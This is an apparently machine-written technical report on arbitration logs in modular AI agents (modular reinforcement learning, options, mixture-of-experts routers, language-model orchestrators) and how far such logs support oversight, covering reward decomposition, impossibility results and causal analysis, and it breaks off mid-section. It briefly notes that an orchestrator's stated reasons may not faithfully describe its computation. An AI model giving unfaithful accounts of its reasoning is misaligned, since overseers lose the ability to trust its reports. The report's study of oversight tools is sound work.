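# Arbitration Logs in Modular AI Agents as a Source of Oversight

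## What an arbitration log records and what oversight needs from it

A modular AI agent consists of several parts that each serve one objective or skill, plus a part that decides which of them acts. An arbitration log records those decisions step by step. Such logs interest people who oversee AI systems because the common alternative, one large network, gives them an action and a very large table of numbers but no obvious place to look for the reason. Whether a log contains the reason depends on how developers built and trained the parts, and on how much the software saved. The broader idea of safety through separate parts also includes Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of bounded services.

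Suppose an agent has to cross a small grid to an exit, and some of the cells hold lava. Its goal-seeking module learned short routes on grids without lava. Its rule-keeping module holds a rule that Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use as an example: if there is lava in front of the agent, the probability of moving forward is zero. At step 41 the exit is three cells ahead and there is lava in between. The log might hold this line:

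| Step | Arbiter's input | Goal module | Rule module | Arbiter's scores | Module that ran | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | lava 1 ahead, exit 3 ahead | forward 0.90, left 0.06, right 0.04 | forward 0, left 0.50, right 0.50 | rule 0.88, goal 0.12 | rule | left |

The numbers are invented, but an overseer could learn from a real line like this one that the modules disagreed about going forward and that the arbiter's scores were not close. If the log kept only the last two columns, nobody could tell afterwards whether the goal module had proposed anything different.

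Terms vary across the literature. In this report, a *module* is a part of an agent that proposes or computes actions for one objective, skill or kind of input. The *arbiter* decides which module acts, or how to combine the modules' outputs. (Wolf and Musolesi call it a "selector"; in language models it is called a "router" or "orchestrator", depending on the design.) The *arbitration log* is the record of what the arbiter chose at each step, along with any inputs, scores and alternatives the software saved. A *single model* is one network with no separately trained parts and no arbiter.

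*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares monolithic and modular designs for an agent that has to keep several internal variables in balance, much as an animal balances hunger and thirst. The monolithic version combines the rewards for all the variables into one number and trains one network on it. The modular version has a separate learner for each variable and combines the learners' suggestions only when the agent has to act.

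### Four kinds of agent with an arbiter

Much of the work on arbiters comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the *reward*, such as +10 for reaching the exit or −100 for stepping in lava. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent can be in. A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), estimates the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. An agent with good Q-values can act by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

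In modular reinforcement learning every module has its own reward and its own Q-values. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner has to cope with every combination of three positions, which makes 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. Split the problem into a food module and a wolf module, and each faces only 625. The arbiter can then work in either of two ways:

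additive arbitration: take the action a with the highest Q₁(s₁, a) + Q₂(s₂, a) + … + Qₙ(sₙ, a)

command arbitration: pick a module m, then take the action that module m prefers in sₘ

Here sᵢ is the portion of the state that module i reads. The food module, for instance, never receives the wolf's position.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides behaviour up over time instead. Its usual building block is the *option*, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define as a triple:

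option o = (I, π, β)

I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the sub-policy that picks actions while the option runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. The arbiter is a policy over options, μ(o | s). In the simplest arrangement, μ picks an option, the sub-policy runs until β ends it, and μ picks again. A log of μ's choices is therefore short, and may reduce hundreds of small movements to a handful of entries. If those entries are "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" (the example Klissarov and colleagues give), a person can follow them far more easily than a list of forces on a robot's joints. Klissarov and colleagues add that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour people can interpret. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reports that researchers developed hierarchical learning to improve performance,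 and that only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works it covers concentrate on making the policy interpretable.

Mixture-of-experts layers are components of large language models. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse version, in which a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, the *experts*, and a router activates a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word):

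y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts i

The input x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. The formula in *EMO* (2026) is nearly the same but adds shared experts that run for every token. A log of the router's choices would leave out the shared experts, since the router never chooses them. The log would still be large, because a model with 30 such layers makes 60,000 selections when it processes a 2,000-token text.

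Tool-using language-model agents work at a scale closer to human reading. The orchestrator is normally a language model itself. It reads the task and the history so far, picks a tool or another agent (a worker), writes an instruction for it, and receives the result:

(k, u) = orchestrator(h); r = worker k applied to u; new h = h plus (k, u, r)

In this schema, h is the history, k the chosen worker, u the instruction and r the result. Keeping the log takes little extra work because the orchestrator already uses the history to make its next choice. The log may also contain the orchestrator's stated reasons in ordinary sentences. These are convenient but can mislead, since a plausible reason may not describe the computation that produced the choice.

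### Which modules have an objective of their own

Readers can safely treat a module's name in a log as the name of a motive only if the module has an objective of its own. Whether it has one depends on training, so a diagram of the agent isn't enough to tell.

Modular reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The wolf module in Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit learns only from a reward about the wolf. Developers can train the modules alongside the arbiter, or train them first and freeze them. But an agent can have separate modules and an arbiter and still not qualify. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers, named stabilize, avoid, approach and explore, that each propose a movement, and an arbiter that weights the proposals. However, training uses one total loss (the quantity that training tries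 to make small) for the whole agent. The name "avoid" describes what the designers intended, and testing is needed to find out whether the controller learned to avoid things.

There is a more general reason for caution. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) shows that one can rewrite any policy over a finite list of actions as a set of bids, one per action, plus a rule that selects among the bids. So anybody could print an "arbitration log" for a single model. It would list a score for each action and mark the winner, and an overseer would learn nothing from it about objectives. The standard that the paper sets is stricter and concerns learning: roughly, whether training can adjust one part independently of the others. In the general setting it considers, the only algorithm its authors knew of that meets the standard is the cloned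 Vickrey society, in which the parts compete in an auction. (Freezing the modules before the arbiter learns is a blunter way of keeping them independent.)

Options fall in between. The definition of an option doesn't require an objective, but many researchers follow the design principle of "one objective per option", according to Klissarov and colleagues. *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021) follows it. Each option has a named subgoal, such as reaching a particular object, and earns extra reward for achieving it, so a log entry corresponds to a purpose. Other methods discover options from data, and their log entries may be just index numbers.

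Ordinary mixture-of-experts layers do not have objective modules. Shazeer and colleagues trained the router and the experts jointly, which remains the normal practice. The whole network learns to predict the next token, and no expert has an objective of its own. Their router tended to settle on the same few experts, because those experts trained faster and were then selected even more often. To counter this, they added a penalty for uneven use. The training recipe in *EMO* also includes a load-balancing term. The router's choices therefore partly reflect a pressure to spread tokens across experts, which has little to do with what the text is about.

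Some models, however, have experts that come much closer to real modules. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) trains separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each beside a frozen expert that preserves the original model. It then merges the experts and trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data. *FlexOlmo* (2025) does something similar at an earlier stage of training, with experts that each learn from their own data set and that developers can later add or remove. The safety scores in the first paper suggest, though, that an expert's label doesn't fully describe its effects. The original model scored 51.3 on safety tests. Adding the mathematics, code and tool-use experts raised the score to 74.9, and adding the safety expert raised it to 94.0. More than half of the improvement therefore came before the safety expert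 was added, perhaps because every expert's training also included general instruction data. An overseer who counted only the safety expert's appearances in a log would miss that earlier improvement.

Workers in tool-using agents vary in how separate they are. A worker may be a calculator, a search engine, a different language model, or the same language model with different instructions. *ScoutRoute* (2026) contrasts mixture-of-experts layers with a router over independently trained language models, which has to work without any joint training of router and experts. Those models are separate workers, whereas a "safety reviewer" that is the same model as the "coder" with a different prompt has a separate role but no separate training.

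### What ran and why it ran

The line for step 41 records which module ran and partly explains why: the rule module ran because its score of 0.88 was higher than the other score, 0.12. The line doesn't show what led to the 0.88. The arbiter may have learned to hand over control when there is lava ahead. Or perhaps every lava cell in training was beside a red wall, and the arbiter learned to hand over control near red walls. The line would look the same in both cases. A log or explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the decision. A log can accurately record which module acted without giving a faithful account of the reason.

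Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, show how far exact record-keeping can go. In their models each router reads two things: the ordinary representation of the token, and a running state of 128 numbers that the experts never receive. After each mixture-of-experts layer the model adds a learned update to the state. The state at any later layer is the sum of those updates, so the state's share in a router's preference for expert a over expert b splits exactly into one piece per earlier layer:

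preference from the state = Σ (wₐ − w_b) · Δs, summed over the earlier layers

where wₐ and w_b are the router's weights for the two experts and Δs is the update after a given layer. The list of pieces is a *routing ledger*. The routers do rely on the state it covers. When Javat and Kazakov removed the state's contribution to a router's scores, the selected pair of experts changed in 87.6% of decisions in one family of small models and 69.9% in another.

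The ledger is hard to fault as bookkeeping, but its designers say it is not a complete causal explanation of routing. It omits anything that reaches the router through the token's ordinary representation. The size of an entry is not the best guide to its effect, either. When the designers deleted an earlier update and let the rest of the model recompute, a score that also accounted for the router's sensitivity to each update predicted the consequences better than the ledger did.

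In very simple agents, a record of what ran can come close to explaining why it ran. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) could explain the switches of its Pac-Man arbiter, whose only varying input was the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat. When an arbiter reads a camera image or a long transcript, finding the reason for a decision requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part or input to see whether the decision changes.

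### Four uses of a log

How much of the "why" an overseer needs depends on what the log is for.

An overseer can often predict an agent's behaviour without knowing what causes it. If the rule module has run on all of the last thousand occasions with lava ahead, it will probably run on the next one, and it hardly matters whether the arbiter responds to the lava or to the red wall. For prediction, the log needs to include the arbiter's inputs and enough entries to cover the situations that matter. It also needs the scores as well as the winner, since a choice made at 0.51 against 0.49 is a poor basis for a forecast. The cause matters more when the agent moves somewhere new. If the walls there are blue, an arbiter that responds to lava should still choose the rule module, but one that responds to red walls may not.

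Finding the cause of a failure is more demanding. If the agent walks into lava, the arbiter may have overridden the rule module's block on moving forward. A faulty sensor may instead have reported an empty cell, so the rule never applied. Or the arbiter may have picked the rule module, but the rule itself was wrong. An investigator can quickly distinguish these cases if the log includes the inputs and every module's proposal, but can't tell a faulty sensor from a faulty rule if it lists only the winning modules. Even the full log only narrows the search. To confirm a cause, the investigator needs to be able to restore the saved state, change the suspected part and run the step again.

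Correcting one part of an agent requires being able to replace it without upsetting the rest, which no log can ensure. Morrison and colleagues offer fairly good evidence that this is possible for separately trained experts. Adding the tool-use expert raised the tool-use score from 19.9 to 45.8, while the code score barely changed (48.1 to 48.3) and the mathematics score fell from 58.5 to 56.5. Modules that learn together are harder to replace individually. Some modules in the rabbit agent learn by Sarsa, a method that updates Q-values from the actions the whole agent actually took, so the food module's Q-values depend partly on how the wolf module behaves. If the wolf module is replaced, the food module's Q-values will still reflect the old agent's behavior, at least until the food module has learned more, so repairing the part that a log correctly identifies may still affect other parts.

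Assigning responsibility requires everything needed to find a cause, plus facts about the people involved. Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to combine modules written by different people, and they give the arbiter its own hand-written reward: 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. These values set the trade-off between eating and staying alive. If the wolf catches the rabbit because the arbiter kept choosing the food module, whoever wrote that module may have done nothing wrong, and the questions should go to whoever wrote the arbiter's reward. Establishing this requires a log that records the version and supplier of each module and of the arbiter, as well as the reward or settings under which the arbiter learned. Readers also need some assurance that nobody has edited or removed entries.

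## Theory: how arbiters combine objectives and what each rule leaves in the log

What a log can contain depends on the rule by which the arbiter turns several modules' scores into one action. Two modules and three actions are enough to show how much the rule matters. Suppose a rabbit has food to its left, with a wolf a little way behind the food, and its modules give these Q-values (the numbers are invented):

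| Action | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Sum if wolf scores are 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| stay | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

### Adding scores or choosing a module

Additive arbitration takes the action with the highest total, Q_joint(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a). Russell and Zimdars (2003) proposed this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each module sends the arbiter a score for every action instead of recommending one. Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method, GM-Sarsa, in the same year. In the example, the rabbit stays where it is, although the food module scores left highest and the wolf module scores right highest. The "module that ran" column from the lava example would have to be blank because neither module won.

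Now suppose a different programmer writes the wolf module and uses rewards ten times larger. The module still ranks going right above staying and staying above going left, and the food module hasn't changed, but the rabbit now goes right. It stays put only if the multiplier is between about 0.83 and 3. With a smaller multiplier it goes left, and with a larger one it goes right.

Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives an example in which scaling up one module's rewards changes the agent's choice. A rabbit has food to its right, with a wolf in between. The food module scores right at 0.8 and left at 0.62 (the dissertation prints 0.72, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the choice), while the wolf module scores right at −0.4 and left at 0.95. The totals are 0.4 for right and 1.57 for left, so the rabbit goes left and survives. If the food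 rewards are ten times larger, the food module's scores become 8.0 and 6.2, the totals become 7.6 and 7.15, and the rabbit goes right, into the wolf.

Command arbitration chooses among modules instead of actions. In Simpkins and Isbell's version, Arbi-Q, the arbiter learns its own Q-values, Q_CA(s, m), which estimate how well the agent will do if module m takes control in state s. Except during random exploration, the module with the highest Q_CA(s, m) gets control.

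With the scores in the table, this agent can go left or right, but it can never stay, whatever the arbiter learns. Simpkins and Isbell list this as a limitation. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing options "compromise actions", which are agreeable to all the modules. The log always has a winner only because the rule excludes these actions, which would leave it without one.

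Choosing one winning module doesn't by itself solve the problem of scale. Gupta and colleagues describe two older command rules that still compare scores across modules. Top-Q gives control to the module with the highest single Q-value, which is the food module here (1.0 against 0.3). W-learning gives control to the module that would lose most if another module chose the action. The food module would lose 0.8 if the rabbit went right, and the wolf module would lose 0.7 if the rabbit went left, so the food module wins again. Multiply the wolf scores by 10 and both rules give control to the wolf module. Arbi-Q avoids this because its arbiter never compares Q-values across modules, and its performance held up when Simpkins and Isbell made the wolf rewards ten times larger.

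### Learning without being in control

A Q-value is partly a forecast of what the agent will do later, and in a modular agent no module controls that. Two standard learning methods deal with this differently. After each action, module i receives its reward rᵢ, the agent reaches a new state s′, and the method moves the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target: rᵢ + γ × the highest Qᵢ(s′, a′) over all actions a′

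Sarsa target: rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A Q-learning module updates as though it will choose every later action itself, which Gupta and colleagues call the "illusion of control". A Sarsa module learns from the actions the whole agent takes, so researchers call it *on-policy*.

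The illusion inflates the totals. When the rabbit is about to enter the state in the table, a Q-learning food module values that state at 1.0, its value for going left, and a Q-learning wolf module values it at 0.3, its value for going right. These add up to 1.3, but the rabbit can't do both, and the best total for any single action is 0.7. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in general, the sum of the modules' separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of their sum. The overestimate is largest where the modules disagree about the best action, which is also where an overseer is most likely to want the log.

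Laroche and colleagues show that this can leave an agent stuck forever. Suppose an agent can collect reward r₁ for module 1, collect reward r₂ for module 2, or wait, and collecting either reward ends the episode. With both rewards equal to 1 and γ at 0.9, each module values waiting at 0.9, since its estimate is based on the assumption that the agent will collect that module's reward on the next step. The sum for waiting is 1.8, against 1 for collecting either reward, so the agent waits, and the sums are the same on the next step. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. The arithmetic in every line of this agent's log would be correct, but each line would contain two forecasts of rewards that the agent never collects.

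*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) reports much the same thing in a trained agent. The agent moved around a grid with separate reward types for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure, and each type had its own Q-learning component. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The component scores showed why. The gold component predicted that the agent would collect gold after any move that didn't end the episode, and taking the treasure would end it. One combined score would have hidden this conflict, which is a good reason to log component scores. But the scores helped find the bug because they were wrong as forecasts of what the agent would do.

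Sarsa removes the illusion, and Russell and Zimdars showed that an agent whose modules all learn by Sarsa reaches a globally optimal policy, whereas local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour. Laroche and colleagues prove that when every module reads the full state, using Sarsa in each module and having the arbiter choose the highest-scoring action is the same as running Q-learning on the whole agent. But they give no general guarantee that learning converges when modules read only part of the state, because each module's target depends on a policy that the other modules are still changing. This is a drawback, since reading less of the state was one of the main reasons to have modules.

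For explanation there is a further wrinkle. Agents usually explore during training by taking some random actions, and developers usually switch this off afterwards. Sarsa's values then describe the exploring agent, not the one in use. Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend a method they call drQ, which finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state and updates every component towards its own value for that action:

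drQ target: r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), for each reward type c

They prove that, when values are stored in a table and the usual conditions on learning hold, drQ converges to the optimal policy and to the correct value of each component under that policy. Both results are needed to read a component score as "how much food this agent will get if it goes left".

### Explaining "stay" from the scores

An additive log has no winner, but it does contain what is needed to compare two actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *reward-difference explanation* for why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ as the list of differences, one for each reward type c:

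Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

For "stay" over "left", the food difference is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 and the wolf difference is 0.2 − (−0.4) = +0.6, so the rabbit trades food for safety at a net gain of 0.1. For "stay" over "right", food contributes +0.3 and the wolf −0.1. The reason the rabbit stayed therefore depends on the alternative. The wolf is why it didn't go left, and the food is why it didn't go right. An investigator who compares staying only with going left will conclude that the rabbit stayed out of caution.

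With a dozen reward types, the full list is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has two parts. Let d be the total size of the differences that count against a₁.

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d

v = the sum of MSX⁺ minus its smallest member

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v

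MSX⁺ contains enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages combined. MSX⁻ contains enough disadvantages to show that every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. For "stay" over "left", d is 0.5, so MSX⁺ contains only the wolf difference. Removing that difference leaves v = 0, so MSX⁻ contains only the food difference. Because there are only two modules and their differences have opposite signs, the explanation is as long as the original list.

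With more modules, the explanation becomes shorter than the full list of differences. Suppose the differences are wolf +0.6, shelter +0.3, rest +0.1, food −0.65 and company −0.1. The disadvantages add up to 0.75. Wolf alone doesn't outweigh them, but wolf and shelter together make 0.9, so they form MSX⁺. Dropping shelter leaves v = 0.6, which food alone exceeds, so food forms MSX⁻. The reader gets three reasons instead of five, and learns that the agent chose safety and shelter at the expense of food. If every difference is positive, both sets are empty because the preferred action is better on every count.

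These explanations give the exact arithmetic of the choice, but they are useful to an overseer only to the extent that the Q-values are accurate and their units comparable. After the change of scale in the first example, the explanation for "right" over "stay" is food −0.3 and wolf +1.0. The wolf term does decide the sum, but the rabbit moved instead of staying only because the unit for measuring danger changed.

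The largest raw score in a log may also have no effect on the choice. If a shelter module gave 5.0 to all three actions, its scores could be the largest on every line without changing which action wins. Taking the differences between a module's scores for different actions removes this problem. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) instead uses an *influence* metric, which leaves out one component and measures how far the preferred action moves. Both modules in the rabbit example have influence by this measure, since the rabbit goes left without the wolf scores and right without the food scores. A component can also have little influence because a stronger one outweighs it.

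A reader can't tell from a wolf difference of +0.6 when the danger would come. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) divides the expected outcome by future time step. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends decomposition beyond the separate rewards. User studies have examined whether people can use reward decomposition explanations.

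### The impossibility result

It would be convenient if some cleverer rule let programmers plug in modules with any reward scale and still allowed compromises. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no fully satisfactory rule exists. Simpkins and Isbell set out the five conditions that the result concerns:

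- Universality: the arbiter can handle any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers action A, the agent takes action A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: preferences between A and B don't depend on whether some other action C is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's Q-values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

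No arbiter can satisfy all five conditions when there are three or more actions, although each condition sounds reasonable. The proof treats the modules as voters and the actions as candidates, then applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. In rough outline, independence means that an arbiter deciding between left and stay can use only each module's scores for those two actions. If the units and zero point of a module's scores are arbitrary, the two scores show only which is higher. The arbiter is therefore combining rankings, and by Arrow's theorem no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets the remaining conditions.

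A majority vote works for two actions, but with three, the majority rankings can form a cycle. Suppose one module ranks left above stay above right, another ranks stay above right above left, and a third ranks right above left above stay. Two of the three rank left above stay, two rank stay above right, and two rank right above left. Whichever action the arbiter takes, a majority of the modules rank another action above it.

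The zero point matters here, though Simpkins and Isbell's wording of the scale condition mentions only multiplication. If zero has a fixed meaning and every score is positive, the arbiter could multiply the modules' scores for each action instead of adding them, and rescaling a module would never change the winner. But this gives up universality, because once scores can be negative, like the wolf module's −0.4, two bad scores can multiply into a good one.

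In practice designers have two main ways out, and they produce quite different logs.

Designers can keep adding scores if they require comparable scales and give up scale invariance. A reader of the log can then check each total and see what the agent traded for what. But the log leaves out the decision about how much food is worth a given risk of being eaten, which someone made when setting the reward functions. In the rabbit example, a modest change to that decision would have changed the action. Unless the log also identifies the reward functions and any multiplier, a reader can reproduce the sum but can't question the weighting behind it.

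Designers can also give the arbiter its own objective. Bhat and colleagues called such an arbiter a "benevolent dictator" but didn't specify its algorithm. Arbi-Q is one possible algorithm. This approach relaxes non-dictatorship if the arbiter counts as a special module. The log records the winning module at every step and the arbiter's score for each module. The modules' own Q-values explain which action the winner proposed but not why it won. The arbiter picks the winner using Q_CA, which combines eating and survival into a single number, just as a single model's Q-values would. The arbiter may also have to read the whole state. In the rabbit's world, its table would then have 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 entries, half as many as a single learner with four actions would need but far more than either module needs.

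I think a less obvious drawback of command arbitration is that much of what was hard to interpret in the single model is now in the arbiter.

A designer could reduce it by splitting the arbiter's reward into a food part and a survival part and logging the arbiter's Q-values for each. Those values would allow a reward-difference explanation of why the arbiter chose one module over another.

Gupta and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their framework, GRACIAS, the arbiter learns from the agent's overall reward, but it outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each module instead of picking one:

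Q_joint(s, a; w) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a)

If the wolf scores are ten times too large, a weight of 1 for food and 0.1 for the wolf restores the original totals, and the rabbit can stay. The log again records compromises, and a reader can compute differences from the weighted scores. The weights are harder to interpret. A wolf weight of 0.1 might mean that the arbiter has learned to treat the wolf as unimportant in this state, or only that the wolf module's scores are on a larger scale. Comparing the weight across many states would help, since a correction for scale should stay the same while importance varies. GRACIAS also trains its modules by Q-learning, so the scores in its log still carry the illusion of control, even if the arbiter learns to compensate for it.

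### Objectives with different time preferences

Agreeing on units is not enough if the modules discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 from the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 from the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives' values gives these totals:

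| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| play forever | 1.00 |
| work forever | 3.00 |
| play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. A log would show the agent taking the highest-valued option every day. Someone reading a single day's entry could reasonably forecast that work would start the next day, and would notice the problem only by reading several days' entries together.

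Pitis proves that this does not depend on the particular numbers. The theorem requires the overall preference to obey the standard axioms of expected utility, stay consistent over time (today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's), and be indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. These conditions must hold for any set of objectives, and no objective may be ignored. A result by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the overall value must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with fixed weights. Suppose the play objective is indifferent between two prospects and the work objective is not. The overall preference between them then depends only on work, so it must discount at work's rate. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, it must also discount at play's rate, which is possible only if the two rates are equal.

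Objectives with different time preferences therefore cannot in general be merged into one *Markovian* reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Pitis proposes letting the reward depend on history, which requires one extra parameter per objective. In the example, the agent could keep a weight for play that is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, each day. On the first day play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day play is worth only 0.28, so the agent works, and it keeps working from then on.

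The log needs to record the current weights, because the agent's choices differ between the two days even though its surroundings and the modules' unweighted scores are the same. Without the weights, a consistent agent would look erratic. An arbiter with its own objective and a single discount factor also avoids the inconsistency by not merging the modules' preferences, but it may prefer one option to another when every module is indifferent between them.

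### Whether training keeps the modules separate

So far the modules have been fixed or nearly so. If training continues, a module named in last month's log may behave differently today. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, which set the standard of independently adjustable parts, also provides a test for it. In its example, one cook at a burrito restaurant heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If contaminated meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change what the second cook does but not how the first heats the tortillas.

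The test applies to *credit assignment*, the process that turns results into corrections for particular parts. The paper represents the whole learning process as a causal graph, including how each part's correction is calculated. The algorithm passes if the corrections are *d-separated* given the previous state of the system, meaning that once we know what the parts were and what they did, no path in the graph still connects one part's correction to another's. Developers can check this before they train anything because it depends only on the algorithm's structure.

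Certain methods that learn Q-values one step at a time pass the test when the sequence of decisions never returns to an earlier state. All policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, fail it. The difficulty is visible in the usual design, where the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. In a small task where only the last of three decisions had to change, an algorithm that passes the test adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

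The parts in this analysis are functions that each bid for one action, so applying the test to a food module and a wolf module extends it. The test also concerns only single corrections, and modules that pass it can still adapt to each other over many steps, as Sarsa modules do. Still, the test is relevant to retraining after an investigation. If developers respond to a wolf-related accident by retraining the whole agent with a policy-gradient method, the food module may change too, which would make its earlier log entries a poorer guide to its future behavior.

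## Theory: when a log entry names a cause

The entry "the rule module acted" can be accurate even if it made no difference which module acted. Suppose the arbiter had handed that step to the goal module, with everything else unchanged. If the agent would then have done something else, the choice of module was a cause of the action; otherwise it was not. This *swap test* applies an idea that *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces to David Hume. The paper also gives the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973, in which E depends on C if E would happen given C and would not happen without it.

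At step 41 of the lava example, the rule module ran and the agent turned left. The goal module gave going forward a probability of 0.90, so if the arbiter had chosen that module, the agent would very probably have walked into the lava. The entry therefore very probably names a cause, but the log line doesn't contain the information needed to determine whether it certainly does.

### Three levels of causal question

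Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

association, P(y | x): how likely is y when we observe x?

intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if we set x ourselves?

counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely is it that y would have happened under x?

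A claim about a log can be at any of these levels, and it needs evidence from the same level or a higher one.

| Claim | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent usually turns when the rule module runs | association | the log |
| Using the rule module more often would prevent accidents | intervention | trials in which someone sets the choice |
| The goal module would have gone forward at step 41 | counterfactual | a replay of step 41, or an exact model of how the agent works |

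Suppose a log shows that the agent enters lava on 2% of the steps when the rule module runs and on 0.1% of the steps when the goal module runs (invented numbers). The rule module may be causing the agent to enter lava, or the arbiter may be choosing that module when lava is already near. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 2% but would not show which explanation is correct. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) ranks causal questions in three levels (observation, intervention and counterfactuals) and proves that, for almost all causal systems, data from one level leave questions at higher levels open.

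The difference between intervention and counterfactual is easier to miss. Suppose the agent's software picks an action by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1, with that range divided among forward, left and right, in that order. The rule module's probabilities were 0, 0.50 and 0.50, so it goes left if u is below 0.50. The goal module goes forward if u is below 0.90. Under an intervention that puts the goal module in control for repeated trials at this spot, the agent would go forward 90% of the time. The counterfactual keeps the u drawn at step 41. The agent went left at that step, so u was below 0.50, and the goal module would certainly have gone forward.

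If the programmer had used the order left, right, forward, the trials would come out the same, but the answer about step 41 would change. Given that u was below 0.50, the goal module would have had a 12% chance of also going left, an 8% chance of going right and an 80% chance of going forward. An overseer needs the code to choose between the two answers, and also needs the value of u to be certain under the second order.

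*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out Pearl's general recipe for such questions. One first infers the unrecorded factors from what happened (u was below 0.50), then makes the change (giving the step to the goal module), and then works out the result with those factors held fixed.

Pearl points out that doctors can't rerun an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have done without it. Researchers can often rerun software from an earlier state. Mueller considers counterfactuals easy to obtain in neural networks, because researchers can read and set every value. Joshi and colleagues, however, call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. They object that researchers who overwrite an internal value usually don't first work out what else to hold fixed. For an agent,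 much of this disagreement depends on how much of the original state somebody saved.

Of the four uses of a log, prediction under unchanged conditions needs only associations, and choosing a repair requires knowing the effects of interventions. The other two, finding the cause of a particular failure and assigning responsibility for it, require counterfactuals. Even these may not require certainty. Pearl describes the "but for" test in civil courts, which requires that the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action. An 88% chance that another choice would have changed the agent's action meets that standard for the action, but whether a different action would have avoided the injury is a separate question.

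### When a log supports exact replay

A *structural causal model*, as Bareinboim and colleagues define it, gives each variable as a function of other variables and of background factors from outside the model. For an agent with command arbitration, it could look like this:

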